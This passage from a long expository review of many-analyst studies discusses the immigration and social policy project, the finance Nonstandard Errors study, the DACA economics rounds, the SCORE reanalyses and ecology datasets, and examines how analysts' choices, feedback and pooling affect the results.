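If only one team uses a method, nobody can separate the method's effect from everything else that team did. The organisers therefore left out the 59 rare features, and any effect of those features counts as unexplained. The remaining 107 features still outnumbered the 87 team-level cases, so the preferred regression contained only 18 variables.

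Analysts' choices can also affect the result in combination. Suppose the estimate is 0.03 when a team uses the stock of immigrants and all countries, or the flow and a subset of countries, and −0.03 for the other two pairings. The average is then zero for each measure and each set of countries, so a regression on the two choices separately would explain nothing, although together they determine the result completely. Breznau and colleagues looked for such pairs in more than a million regressions, but with so few teams they could include at most seven pairs at a time, and none of their searches explained more of the total variation. But a later simulation by Saltelli and colleagues, cited in Borjas and Breznau's *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (2026), found that more complex combinations account for much of the meaningful variation.

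The most informative check is the comparison with a multiverse analysis, in which a computer ran 2,304 versions of the model. There, 23 decisions explained just over 16% of the variance. Breznau and colleagues emphasise how much less of the variance decisions explained among the real teams. But the organisers had specified all 2,304 models themselves, so every choice was known, and the same approach still left about 84% unexplained. This kind of regression would therefore miss most of the unexplained variance among the real teams even with a full record of every choice. The gap of 11 or 12 percentage points between the two analyses is better evidence of unrecorded decisions, though some of it must come from the rare features that the organisers recorded and then dropped.

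Most of the variance also lies within teams. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, attribute 11.2% of the total to differences between teams. About 82% of that part was unexplained, or 9 of the 95.2 unexplained points. The other 86 points are differences among models that the same team submitted, often for different survey questions. The sociologist Per Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, had objected that the headline figure mixed the two. He pointed out that variation among a team's own models is normal and that researchers routinely report it. Brady and Finnigan's original article had 174 estimates, which also ranged from negative to positive. Breznau and Rinke answered that 11.2% is not trivial, and that differences between teams led to opposite conclusions, which usually become a paper's headline.

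### Small effects in large surveys

Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023), in *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes*, questioned whether the estimates varied much. Ninety per cent of them lay between −0.037 and 0.037. An estimate of 0.037 means that when immigration rises by one unit, support for social policy rises by 3.7% of its standard deviation. That is less than a fifth of the conventional threshold for a small effect. With tens of thousands of respondents, even an estimate this small can be statistically significant, so teams with nearly the same estimates could end up in different categories.

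Breznau and colleagues standardised both variables, so the unit for 0.037 should be one standard deviation of immigration, which makes the effects small. If the unit were one percentage point of the population, a ten-point rise would go with a change of 0.37 standard deviations, which is not negligible.

Mathur and colleagues also estimated how much the effects would vary without sampling error, and got an even narrower range, from −0.014 to 0.014. That range is probably too narrow, because such methods understate the spread among teams that share a dataset. But the teams used different questions, countries and years, so some of the variation is sampling error, and a fair range lies somewhere between the two.

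In *Reply to Mathur et al.* (2023), Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke conceded that they should have paid more attention to effect sizes, but added that the analysts had relied on significance too. The share of significant results was by far the best predictor of a team's conclusion, and 23 conclusions supported the hypothesis even though the effects were consistently small. Their study is good evidence that researchers given the same weak data will draw different conclusions, but poor evidence that they will calculate very different effects.

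### Several hypotheses under one name

The hypothesis could be read in more than one way, as could the question about referees in the football study. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), which gave AI programs the same task, has a long version in which a greater stock of foreign persons, or a greater increase in the stock, "leads the public to become less supportive of social policy". Either the size of the foreign-born population or a rapid rise in it could matter without the other. The word "leads" also makes the claim causal, while the data are observations of countries that differ in many other ways.

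Engzell counts two measures of immigration, or four with alternative sources, and six outcomes. Some models compared countries, and others followed changes within them. With so many implied hypotheses, he thinks it would be remarkable if the results did not vary. He also argues that the project replicated the original null finding, since most estimates were close to zero. Breznau and Rinke agreed that more precise theory and estimands might reduce the variation, but said that nobody yet had evidence of how much. They had wanted to reproduce a common situation in social science, where researchers have a loosely worded hypothesis and data that seem suitable for it.

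Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl, who reanalysed the football data, turned such objections into general requirements in *Toward a more credible assessment of the credibility of science*. They argue that organisers should identify where the variation comes from, give analysts incentives like those of ordinary research, and combine the results with a proper meta-analysis. In their view, some recent many-analyst studies did not do this and so gave too pessimistic a picture of science. *New Publication*, a summary from their department at LMU Munich, adds that organisers should double-check all data processing and analysis, because exaggerated uncertainty can damage public trust.

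The immigration study does fairly well on checking. The organisers reran every team's code, which exposed coding mistakes and models the teams had not intended, and some teams' results and conclusions changed. The study does less well on the other requirements. The variation mixes different outcomes, readings and methods, and the main results do not include a pooled estimate. The incentives also differed from those of ordinary research, because a team contributing one of 73 analyses has less to lose from careless work than someone publishing a separate article.

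### The analysts' own views on immigration

Before the teams saw any data, the organisers asked each researcher whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed, on a scale from 0 (tougher) to 6 (more relaxed). Nearly half chose 5 or 6, only 7.7% chose 1 or 2, and nobody chose 0. In 2022, Breznau and colleagues found no significant link between these answers and the results. Breznau and the economist George Borjas re-examined this link in a January 2026 paper, which classified a team as pro-immigration if more than half of its members had chosen 5 or 6, and as anti-immigration if even one member had chosen 1 or 2.

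| Teams | Number | Average estimate | Average peer rating of methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-immigration | 31 | 0.014 | −0.33 |
| Moderate | 31 | −0.008 | 0.35 |
| Anti-immigration | 9 | −0.019 | 0.03 |

A positive estimate means immigration raises support for social policy. The gap of 0.033 between the pro- and anti-immigration teams is small, but it grew to 0.085 (standard error 0.031) when Borjas and Breznau adjusted for team size, experience and especially the mix of academic disciplines in each team. They also found that 11.9% of the anti-immigration teams' estimates were significantly negative, compared with 2.8% for the pro-immigration teams. There were only nine anti-immigration teams, so one or two that submitted many models could have produced much of that difference.

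Borjas and Breznau traced about two thirds of the adjusted gap to combinations of five choices: whether to merge the survey questions into one score, whether to measure immigration as a stock or a flow, whether to use a multilevel model (one that allows for people in the same country and year resembling one another), whether to include all countries, and whether to include the 2016 survey. The expected result for each combination was the average of all estimates that used it. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations with the lowest expected results, and only pro-immigration teams used those with the highest. The expected results for those combinations are therefore averages of the same teams' estimates, which makes the calculation partly circular and the two-thirds figure likely too high.

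They attribute the earlier null result to the 2022 regression holding the design choices constant. If analysts' views affect results by leading them to choose particular designs, comparing only analysts with similar designs hides the effect. Ana had the same reason for not holding the autumn mark constant in the tutoring example. The argument is sound, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the 2022 paper also reported correlations between the teams' views and their average estimates without holding any design choices constant, and these were not significant either.

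The discipline adjustment seems to matter more. In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) reproduced the published numbers but concluded that they depended on a coding error. Borjas and Breznau had grouped the teams by discipline and given each group its own baseline. According to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, which summarises the comment, four teams were alone in their groups. A baseline for a single team absorbs that team's average, so the team does not influence the estimated effect of ideology. The four teams had 80 estimates that contradicted the ideology hypothesis, and once Auspurg and Brüderl included them, the effect was no longer significant. It also disappeared when they used the scale and weights of the 2022 paper.

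In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau called the claim of a coding error false and saw no reason to correct their conclusions. They can point out that the result in the original article held under two other ways of classifying disciplines, and that they adjusted for discipline because training may shape both a researcher's politics and methods. The critics object that a link that appears only after an adjustment is often a sign of a badly specified model, unless a theory explains why the adjustment should reveal it.

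Each side ran a multiverse analysis in support of its case. Borjas and Breznau found an effect of ideology in 88% of 883 models, using a lenient threshold of p < 0.10. Auspurg and Brüderl found none in 81 of 84 models, and the three exceptions were the original model and two close variants. Each pair of researchers chose the models they thought defensible, so the two percentages cannot settle whether ideology had an effect. An effect that depends on four of 71 teams is at best a hypothesis for a new study. That study would also need an outcome for which researchers' political views clearly predict the result they would favour. A reader noted under the blog post that some libertarians favour immigration because they expect it to reduce support for welfare.

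The dispute makes little difference to the pooled average here. Suppose that Borjas and Breznau are right, and that pro-immigration teams report estimates 0.027 higher than moderate teams, and anti-immigration teams 0.057 lower. With 31 pro-immigration teams and 9 anti-immigration teams, their views would shift the average of all 71 teams by only about 0.005, because the two effects partly cancel out. The shift would be more than five times as large if every team were pro-immigration.

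### What an average of these models could tell

The effect of interest concerns countries, and everyone interviewed in one country in one year has the same immigration figure. Suppose that an analyst compares J countries in a single year, with n respondents in each. Individual answers have a standard deviation of σ_i, and the countries' average answers differ for reasons other than immigration with a standard deviation of σ_c. For a rise in immigration of one standard deviation, the standard error is approximately

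√((σ_c² + σ_i²/n)/J)

With invented but reasonable values of σ_i = 1, σ_c = 0.3, n = 1,000 and J = 31, this gives a standard error of 0.054. Interviewing ten times as many people leaves it at 0.054, because n affects only the smaller of the two terms. An analyst who treated the 31,000 respondents as unrelated would calculate a standard error of about 0.006. An estimate of 0.037 would then appear to be about six standard errors from zero, when it is less than one. The real teams often allowed for grouping, but some grouped by country, some by survey year and some by combinations of the two, which would give different standard errors for similar estimates.

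Each additional survey year adds less information than the first, because a country's attitudes in 2006 resemble its attitudes in 1996. Analysts can use the repeated surveys to follow changes within each country, which removes the effects of lasting differences between countries, such as political history. But this leaves only a few changes per country, so the standard error may rise. A team that compares countries instead risks attributing the effects of those lasting differences to immigration.

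Averaging 71 teams' results makes the last term of the error formula, b² + se² + τ²/K, negligible. In the invented example, though, se alone is larger than nine out of ten of the estimates the real teams reported. Pooling could therefore rule out a large association, but it could not distinguish a small negative effect from a small positive one or from none. If most teams failed to adjust for the same differences between countries, pooling could not reduce the resulting bias, b, either.

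Weighting each group in the table above by its number of teams gives an approximate overall average of 0.0002, which is practically zero. This may be partly because every team had just reproduced a null result, which Borjas and Breznau think may have drawn the later estimates toward zero.

A proper pooled estimate would also require choosing one number per team. Holzmeister and colleagues left this study out of their review because it was unclear which of each team's estimates to use. Averaging a team's 12 models would mix pensions with housing and immigrant stock with immigrant flow. Most of the 12 conclusions that the hypothesis could not be tested must also have come from teams that submitted estimates, and those estimates would be averaged in as ordinary evidence.

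Breznau and colleagues acknowledge that their project did not strengthen or weaken the evidence for the hypothesis. They recommend gathering new data when existing results can no longer advance a field, and Engzell suspects that more suitable data would have brought the teams' results closer together.

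## Finance and economics: feedback, shared designs and shared data preparation

The immigration study measured disagreement but provided little evidence about what would have reduced it. Two larger projects, one in finance and one in labour economics, had teams repeat the same analysis several times and changed the conditions between rounds.

### Six questions about one market

In *Nonstandard Errors* (Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues, 2024), 164 teams of one or two researchers analysed 720 million trade records from 2002 to 2018. The trades were in EuroStoxx 50 index futures, contracts whose value follows a basket of large euro-area shares. The organisers stated six hypotheses, each saying that some feature of the market had not changed over time. Each team chose how to measure each feature, then reported its average yearly change in per cent and a standard error.

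The most abstract feature was market efficiency, or how closely prices follow a random walk, in which past movements do not help predict the next one. The simplest was the share of trading that exchange members did for clients instead of for themselves, since each record showed which it was.

Menkveld and colleagues call the disagreement between teams the nonstandard error, because it arises where researchers have no standard way to analyse the data. They measure it with the interquartile range, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the teams' estimates. All figures in the table are in per cent a year. The teams received feedback before the final round.

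| Feature | Median estimate, first round | Interquartile range, first round | Median standard error, first round | Median estimate, final round | Interquartile range, final round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −1.1 | 6.7 | 2.5 | −1.1 | 2.6 |
| Trading cost, all market orders | 0.0 | 7.5 | 5.0 | −2.3 | 4.3 |
| Clients' share of trading | −3.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 | −2.9 | 1.7 |
| Trading cost, clients' orders | 0.1 | 5.9 | 4.4 | −0.2 | 2.4 |
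| Market orders as a share of clients' orders | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Clients' trading revenue | 0.0 | 21.4 | 9.7 | 0.0 | 1.1 |

If results follow a bell curve, their interquartile range is about 1.35 standard deviations. The interquartile range of 6.7 points for market efficiency therefore implies a between-analyst standard deviation, τ, of about 5 points, twice the typical standard error. Across the six features, τ ranges from 0.6 to 2 times the standard error. Including the variation from analysts' choices would make a typical standard error 1.2 to 2.2 times as large, well below the median of 4.08 times that Holzmeister and colleagues found in the social sciences.

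The interquartile range excludes extreme results, and this study had some. One team reported that market efficiency had risen by 74,491% a year, and another that clients' trading costs had changed by −6,275,383% a year. Removing the second estimate reduces the standard deviation for its hypothesis from 490,024 to 245.

Averaging percentage changes, a common way of calculating a trend, can produce such numbers. Suppose that a measure alternates daily between 100 and 110. It rises by 10% one day and falls by 9.1% the next, so the average daily change is about 0.45%. Multiplying this by 250 trading days makes a measure with no trend appear to grow by 114% a year. Fitting a straight line or averaging changes in the logarithm avoids the problem, but 60% of teams averaged percentage changes, and 37% of all teams worked with daily figures. When Menkveld and colleagues averaged percentage changes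 in market efficiency, the median result was −23,000% a year from daily data, −200% from monthly data and −4.56% from yearly data.

Some teams also measured different things. Analysts can measure market efficiency by comparing price movements over shorter and longer intervals, which shows how far prices depart from a random walk. Almost all analyses that compared seconds with minutes showed efficiency falling, while those that compared days with months split about evenly between rising and falling. A market could become less efficient within the day and more efficient over a month, so the teams probably disagreed partly because they were estimating different quantities. For clients' trading revenue, which can be negative, teams had to decide whether to count a growing loss as a positive or negative change. About a fifth chose positive, which reverses the sign of the answer.

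Menkveld and colleagues listed between six and nine such choices per hypothesis, asked each team which options were closest to its own, and ran the analysis with each combination that a team had picked. The results varied about as much as the teams' reported estimates. But the result from a team's combination poorly predicted the estimate that team had reported. The listed choices are therefore enough to cause disagreement of this size, but they do not explain why a particular team got its estimate.

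### What the quality ratings explained

The 2021 draft and the published version of *Nonstandard Errors* differ on whether better work went with closer agreement. The draft's abstract reports that disagreement among the teams varied "only weakly" with their credentials, the reproducibility of their results or their peer ratings. The published version reports that disagreement was smaller for more reproducible and more highly rated work.

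The organisers themselves reached different conclusions from the same data when they changed their method between the two versions. The draft used ordinary regressions of the squared distance from the average, which a few extreme estimates can dominate, and most of its results were not significant. After comments from the journal's referees, the organisers modelled the quartiles directly. Disagreement was then 33% smaller for a rise of one standard deviation in the peer rating and 25% smaller for the same rise in reproducibility. A 10% rise in reproducibility went with about 1.2% less disagreement in the draft and 1.1% less in the published version, so the size of that link hardly changed. The published analysis is the better one because extreme values in the data could distort the draft's results.

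Reproducibility is the stronger of the two pieces of evidence. Cascad, a French certification agency, reran each team's code and scored how closely it reproduced the reported numbers. That score does not depend on whether the numbers look plausible. The peer ratings came from 34 experienced researchers who read the teams' papers, including the results, and saw the authors' names. They may have marked down a method because its result was absurd, as reviewers may have done in the football study.

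Credentials had little overall effect on how much teams disagreed, because their separate effects offset one another. Teams with a publication in a leading journal disagreed more with one another, while teams that included a senior academic or had two members disagreed less.

Estimates from highly rated teams varied less, but none of the quality measures was related to the median estimate. Weighting the teams by their ratings would therefore give nearly the same pooled answer as taking the median of all the teams' estimates.

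### Four rounds of feedback

The teams submitted results four times between January and June 2021. They worked in secrecy at first. Each team could then revise its work after receiving comments from two anonymous evaluators, and again after seeing the five highest-rated papers without the authors' names. In the last round, teams could report any estimate they now believed, even one from another team's paper that they could not have programmed themselves.

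The interquartile range fell by 47% over the four rounds. About 13 percentage points of that drop came after the evaluators' comments, 24 after the five papers and 10 in the last round. The margins of error around these steps are too wide to say which mattered most. The distance between the tenth and ninetieth percentiles fell by 68%, and more than half of that drop followed the evaluators' comments, so the comments may have helped mainly by catching gross errors.

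The interquartile range for the question about clients' share of trading, the most precise of the six, grew from 1.2 to 1.7, while the range for clients' trading revenue shrank from 21.4 to 1.1. Feedback seems to have helped most on the questions where teams' estimates initially differed most.

Every team received the same feedback at the same time, so the study has no comparison group. The teams might also have drawn closer together if they had simply had three more chances to look at their work. Menkveld and colleagues suggest that disagreement in published work is probably smaller still, since articles go through more feedback and journals reject weak ones. They add that researchers who keep trying analyses until a result becomes significant probably narrow the range of published estimates further and may also bias them.

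The teams underestimated how much they would disagree. Menkveld and colleagues asked them to predict the standard deviation of the estimates and offered $300 to a random fifth of the teams if a prediction came within 50% of the true figure. The predictions were 72% too low on average. Teams could not have been expected to foresee an estimate of −6,275,383%, but most were still too low after the organisers trimmed the top and bottom 2.5% of estimates. The exception was again the simple question about clients' share, where the average prediction was only 9% too low.

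### One policy, three sets of rules

Huntington-Klein and Portner (2025), in *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, varied how much freedom the analysts had, not just the feedback they received. All 146 teams that finished studied Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), a 2012 United States programme that gave some undocumented immigrants who had arrived as children a two-year work permit. The teams estimated how much eligibility changed the probability of working at least 35 hours a week in 2013 to 2016 among people of Mexican ethnicity born in Mexico. The data came from the American Community Survey, a large yearly survey that questions different people each time.

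The teams did the task three times. In the free round, they chose their own research design. In the shared-design round, they had to compare the change in full-time work among non-citizens aged 26 to 30 in June 2012 who met the programme's conditions with the change among people aged 31 to 35 who met every condition except the age limit. In the shared-data round, the design stayed the same, but the organisers supplied a finished dataset with the groups already marked and told teams not to clean it further or drop anyone.

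The table leaves out one team that misunderstood the question. Estimates and standard errors are in percentage points.

| | Free round | Shared design | Shared design and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median estimate | 3.0 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Interquartile range | 3.7 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| Interquartile range, more weight to precise estimates | 3.1 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Median standard error | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Median sample size | 179,960 | 25,414 | 17,382 |
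| Teams with a significant effect | 78% | 60% | 64% |

Agreement between teams got worse when the organisers imposed a design and improved when they also supplied the data, but none of Huntington-Klein and Portner's pre-planned comparisons of variance between rounds was significant. The variance depends heavily on a few extreme results, which all three rounds had. Even with the finished dataset, one team reported an effect of −81 points and another reported 65.

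### Why a shared design did not help

Only 47 of the 145 teams wrote code that exactly matched the written definition of the eligible group. Most of the mistakes were small. For example, the programme required people to have arrived before their 16th birthday, but about one team in seven also included those who arrived at 16. A few mistakes were larger, such as including citizens. Four teams apparently misread the survey's code for military service and included people who had never served where the rules called for veterans.

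Small slips add up because the definition had many parts. On each of six conditions (ethnicity, birthplace, citizenship, age at arrival, age in 2012, and schooling or military service), between 74% and 81% of teams used the expected rule. If slips on different conditions were unrelated, only about 23% of teams would get all six right.

The estimates formed two clusters in this round, one near the results of the free round and one near the later results from the shared data. The higher cluster came from teams that had followed the definition exactly. Huntington-Klein and Portner conclude that agreement fell largely because some teams did not follow the definition exactly. The smaller samples may also have contributed. When teams work with about 25,000 people instead of 180,000, adding or leaving out a few thousand changes the estimate more, partly by chance.

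The mistakes also seem to have pushed results in one direction. The instructions for the two later rounds specified the same quantity, but the median rose from 3.2 to 5.0 once every team had the correct groups. Counting people as eligible when the programme did not cover them would lower the estimates, because it dilutes a real difference. Averaging the results of 145 teams in the shared-design round would not have removed such an error. The evidence is mixed, because the finished dataset also left out 2012, and the mean, which extreme results dominate, barely changed (4.4 and 4.5).

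Teams that were given the data still chose different models and control variables. Across all three rounds, 64% of submissions used a set of controls that nobody else had used. Huntington-Klein and Portner consider the effect of these choices small, but average estimates ranged from 3.1 points among analyses that controlled for race to 5.4 among those that controlled for years in the country. That gap is nearly as large as the interquartile range in the last round, though they point out that comparing the highest and lowest of many averages exaggerates such gaps.

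All teams did the three rounds in the same order, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. But teams showed little sign of sticking to their earlier answers, as the correlation between a team's estimates in the free and shared-data rounds was 0.02.

### What constraints do to the pooled answer

Closer agreement does not make the average more precise. Dividing the interquartile ranges by 1.35 gives a between-team standard deviation (τ) of about 2.7 points in the free round and 2.0 in the shared-data round. Adding the median standard errors makes a single team's total uncertainty about the same in both rounds, at 2.8 and 2.7 points. But the uncertainty of an average of 145 teams, calculated as √(se² + τ²/K), is 0.7 points in the free round and 1.8 in the shared-data round. The constraints reduced disagreement but also removed most of the sample, and averaging across teams cannot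 make up for that loss of data.

The free round's smaller figure is partly misleading, because its average mixes several estimands and the formula leaves out shared error. That round had a known shared error, because the organisers forgot to tell the teams that applicants needed a high-school education or military service, and 115 of the 145 teams did not apply this condition.

The same oversight shows the risk of centralising data preparation. Suppose different ways of preparing the data typically shift the result by 2 points, and these shifts average out to zero. If 145 teams each prepare the data themselves, the average of their results is off by about 2/√145, or 0.17 points. If the organisers choose one of these ways for everyone, the teams will agree more closely, but they will all be off by the same amount, typically 2 points.

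Centralising data preparation was probably right for the DACA task, because the programme's rules determine who was eligible and the organisers could check their code against them. Where no such rules exist, as with the treatment of outliers in the finance data, a shared dataset would hide a choice on which the teams would have differed.

Huntington-Klein and Portner accept some variation between researchers, but think researchers should have a reason for departing from common practice. They recommend teaching data cleaning in doctoral programmes and publishing the code for it, since many journals now ask only for the code that runs the final models.

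### Feedback with a comparison group

The economics project also tested peer review and, unlike the finance project, included a comparison group. After each round, the organisers randomly assigned two thirds of the teams to pairs that reviewed each other's work anonymously. The remaining third neither gave nor received reviews. Reviewed teams did not agree more closely than the others, either in their revised results or in the next round. Partners' results moved closer together after the free round, but after the shared-design round the unreviewed teams converged more.

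This is better evidence about cause than the finance study offers, but it concerns a weaker kind of feedback. Revision was optional, and fewer than 30 teams revised their work in any round, whereas the finance teams had to report new results at each stage. The reviewers were fellow participants, while the finance evaluators were mostly senior academics. Unlike the finance teams, these teams did not see a selection of top-rated papers. Critical comments alone may do little, while seeing top-rated papers and having to report new results may do more. If so, some of the convergence in finance may have been copying.

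### Correction or copying

Feedback can make teams' answers more accurate on average without improving the pooled answer. If every team moves halfway towards the group's average, the differences between teams halve and the variance falls to a quarter. By the crowd-error identity, individual teams then do better on average, but the group's average does not change.

The average can also get worse if teams move towards a few prominent results. For market efficiency, τ was about 5 points in the first round. If the teams' deviations were independent, analysts' choices would give the average of 164 teams an error of about 5/√164, or 0.4 points. If all the teams then adopted the average of the five papers they had seen, and those five were no better than the rest, the error would rise to 5/√5, or 2.2 points, because the average would reflect only five teams' choices. The five papers had the highest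 ratings, so they may well have been better than the rest. Higher ratings predicted less scatter, but nobody could check whether they also predicted accuracy.

Psychologists and computer scientists have studied this problem using questions with known answers. In an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues (2011), people's guesses at factual questions converged when they saw one another's guesses, but the crowd's average did not become more accurate. Becker and colleagues (2017) found that the average did improve when everyone in a network had equal influence, whereas in networks with one central person it tended to move towards that person's estimate, whether or not it was accurate. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and concluded that the effect of a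 network's structure depends on how the initial estimates are distributed, so structure alone cannot predict the outcome. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* explains that people in such experiments tend to move towards the more common values, so a crowd that starts out biased can agree on a number far from the truth. Individuals may still benefit. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, participants in groups of six judged proportions over three rounds, and their median error on a scale of 0 to 100 fell from 11.9 to 10.0 to 9.8.

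Showing every finance team the same five papers resembles a centralised network, but giving individual teams private comments from evaluators does not. The comparison is loose because a guess at a fact takes seconds and comes without an explanation, whereas the teams could read and judge the methods behind an estimate. Feedback that includes methods can expose a mistake, such as multiplying average daily changes by 250.

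The true value of what the teams were estimating was unknown in both projects, so it is unclear whether convergence brought them closer to it. The economics project comes closest to showing that it did, because the definition of eligibility had a right answer and giving it to the teams removed verifiable errors. This did not show the programme's effect on full-time work. In finance, the disappearance of absurd estimates was surely an improvement, but the rest of the convergence is harder to interpret. The median for market efficiency stayed at −1.1% a year. The median for trading costs on all market orders moved from 0.0 to −2.3% a year, and a fall of 2.3% a year adds up to about a third over the period studied. The feedback may have corrected a mistake that many teams shared, or the teams may have followed a few persuasive papers. Pooling the final submissions instead of the first would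 change the conclusion from no change in trading costs to a substantial fall.

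## One hundred published studies with at least five analysts each

The organisers of these projects chose their own questions and datasets, and someone who wants to study disagreement has a reason to choose a messy dataset or a field without an agreed method. In 2024, Holzmeister and colleagues found only eight published many-analyst studies in the social sciences. So few hand-picked cases cannot show how often an ordinary published result depends on who analysed the data. Aczel and colleagues therefore randomly sampled 100 published studies and recruited 457 analysts, who produced 504 reanalyses, at least five per study.

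### Choosing the claims

The studies came from SCORE, a programme on the reliability of research. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded it, according to *Same Data, Different Results* (2026), a press statement from the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law. SCORE started with about 30,000 articles published from 2009 to 2018 in 62 journals across ten fields, including economics, psychology and criminology. It then took a stratified random sample of 600, dividing the articles into groups and drawing at random from each.

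Aczel and colleagues took one claim from each article. Each claim had to state the direction of an effect and correspond to a single significant statistical test in the article. They worded claims in everyday concepts instead of statistical terms and cut rhetoric, so that "dramatically increased" became "increased". They left out articles if the claims were too ambiguous to match to one test, if they could not get the data, or if SCORE had tried and failed to reproduce the published result.

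These exclusions probably make the sample more robust than the literature as a whole, because unclear claims and irreproducible results are the most likely to fail on reanalysis. The sample also contains only positive findings, so it provides no evidence on how often published null results would hold up.

### Conclusions agreed more often than numbers

Of the 504 reanalyses, 371 (74%) reached the original conclusion, 122 (24%) found no effect or were inconclusive, and 11 (2%) found the opposite effect. The press statement from the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law is therefore misleading in calling the analysts' conclusions "completely different" from the original ones.

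The effect sizes agreed much less than the conclusions did. Aczel and colleagues decided in advance to treat two results as the same if they were within 0.05 of each other in Cohen's *d*. Only 34% of the 396 comparable reanalyses were that close to the original, and 57% were within 0.20. In only 5 of the 95 studies with a known original effect size were all the reanalyses within 0.05. The median original effect was 0.43, so a reanalysis could find an effect 0.20 smaller and still conclude that there was one. The brain-scan study had the reverse pattern, with similar maps but different conclusions.

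A tolerance of 0.05 is strict. In an experiment with two groups of 100 people, the standard error of *d* is about 0.14, and reducing it to 0.05 would take about 800 people per group. Many of the reanalyses that fell outside this tolerance were therefore closer to the original than a repeat of the study would have been. Conversion to *d* may also have created some of the differences, but the instructions analysts received for producing these numbers should have brought the results closer together. A tolerance of 0.20 is lenient, as it is nearly half the median effect.

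The reanalyses also tended to find smaller effects. The mean effect size fell from 0.73 in the original articles to 0.49, and the median from 0.43 to 0.35. Aczel and colleagues suggest that the original authors may have leaned towards large effects, that the reanalysts may have leaned towards small ones, or both.

Selection by journals could produce the same gap even if neither the original analysts nor the reanalysts were biased. Suppose different analyses of one dataset give estimates spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.5, and only estimates above 0.35 are significant. If journals publish only significant results, the published estimates will average about 0.43, while reanalyses will average 0.35. Averaging several reanalyses removes this exaggeration. But journals also favour samples that show a larger effect by chance, and reanalysing the same data does not correct for that.

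Only new data can remove the second kind. SCORE also repeated 274 published findings with fresh data. In *Evaluation of replication success*, López-Nicolás (2026) combined each original result with its repeat, using methods that correct for bias in the original. The combined estimates were much closer to the repeats than to the originals.

### How "robust" moves from 34% to 80%

The share of claims that count as robust depends on how many reanalysts must agree with the original conclusion.

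| Rule | Claims that pass, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| All reanalysts agree | 34 |
| More than 80% agree | 39 |
| More than half agree | 80 |

The 34 claims in the first row are unrelated to the 34% of effect sizes that fell within 0.05 of the original.

The middle rule, "more than 80%", adds only five claims because most panels had exactly five members. Four out of five is exactly 80%, so a claim with a five-member panel still needed all five to pass. Judging by the published totals, more than 50 claims would have passed if the rule had been "at least 80%".

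Unanimity also becomes harder to reach as panels grow. If every analyst had a 74% chance of agreeing with the original, whatever the claim, all five analysts on a panel would agree 22% of the time (0.74⁵), and all ten on a larger panel 5% of the time. The actual rate of unanimous agreement was higher, at 34%, because some claims are more solid than others. It would still fall with more analysts per claim, just as the gap between the highest and lowest results grows with the number of teams. A majority rule doesn't have this problem, but it passes a claim that two analysts in five reject.

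Replications with new data face the same difficulty. SCORE used thirteen methods to judge whether a replication had succeeded, and López-Nicolás found that none could do so reliably at typical sample sizes. When the original and replication results were combined, 59% to 81% of findings showed an effect, depending on the method.

Aczel and colleagues conclude that no threshold is right for every purpose, because people need different degrees of precision. Someone who only wants to know an effect's direction can be fairly reassured, since 2% of reanalyses reversed it. Someone comparing a programme's benefits with its cost needs to know the effect's size, which was much less stable.

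### What went with agreement

Results from experiments were more robust to reanalysis than results from observational studies. All reanalysts agreed with the original study on nearly half of the claims from experiments and on fewer than a third of those from observational studies. Individual reanalysts agreed with the original 13 percentage points more often for experiments, and their effect sizes varied less. This is likely because experimenters control how the data are generated and record fewer variables, so analysts have fewer choices. Aczel and colleagues ran no significance tests and treat such comparisons as hypotheses for later studies.

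Agreement did not differ much between economics, political science and psychology, the only fields with enough studies to compare. Larger samples did not bring the results closer to the original either. More data reduce sampling error, but analysts still have to choose which variables to control for.

Analysts who rated their own statistical expertise highly were no more likely to match the original result, but this is a weak test because most of them gave themselves high ratings. Peer evaluation did not explain the differences either, and analyses of medium quality agreed with the original somewhat more often than those of high quality. Aczel and colleagues say that the finance study had the same result. That is true of the level of the finance teams' estimates, but in the published version of that study, better-rated teams disagreed less with one another.

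Reading the original article may have led some analysts to copy its method and others to avoid it. Only 8% said they already knew the study. Those analysts reached a different conclusion 17% of the time, compared with about 26% for analysts overall, but their effect sizes were hardly any closer to the original. Some disagreement may also come from undetected coding mistakes.

### Nestlings and seedlings

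Two datasets, each analyzed by many people, show what a panel of five would miss. In *Same data, different analysts*, Gould, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recruited 246 ecologists and evolutionary biologists for two questions. The first was how far competition with siblings affects the growth of nestling blue tits. The data covered 3,720 chicks from an experiment in an English wood, where researchers had moved chicks between nests to make broods larger or smaller. The second was how grass cover influences the number of young eucalyptus trees, and the data for it came from a survey of 351 plots in Australia.

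Gould and colleagues converted the results to a version of the correlation coefficient that is nearly equal to the ordinary one when values are small. Some teams submitted more than one result.

| | Blue tits | Eucalyptus |
|---|---|---|
| Results | 131 | 79 |
| Average effect | −0.35 | −0.09 |
| Lowest and highest | −1.55 and 0.38 | −4.47 and 0.39 |
| Spread (τ) | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Spread without the four most extreme results | 0.26 | 0.10 |
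| Significantly negative, not significant, significantly positive | 93, 36, 2 | 15, 53, 11 |
| Teams concluding: negative, none, mixed, positive | 64, 5, 5, 0 | 18, 31, 8, 6 |

Most of the eucalyptus results were close together, and a few outliers accounted for nearly all the spread. The outliers came mainly from teams that had analysed a small part of the data, in one case 18 observations. The blue tit results were spread almost continuously over a wide range. The blue tit analysts had more choices to make, including whether to measure growth by weight or leg length, and about half of the analyses left out 29% or more of the chicks.

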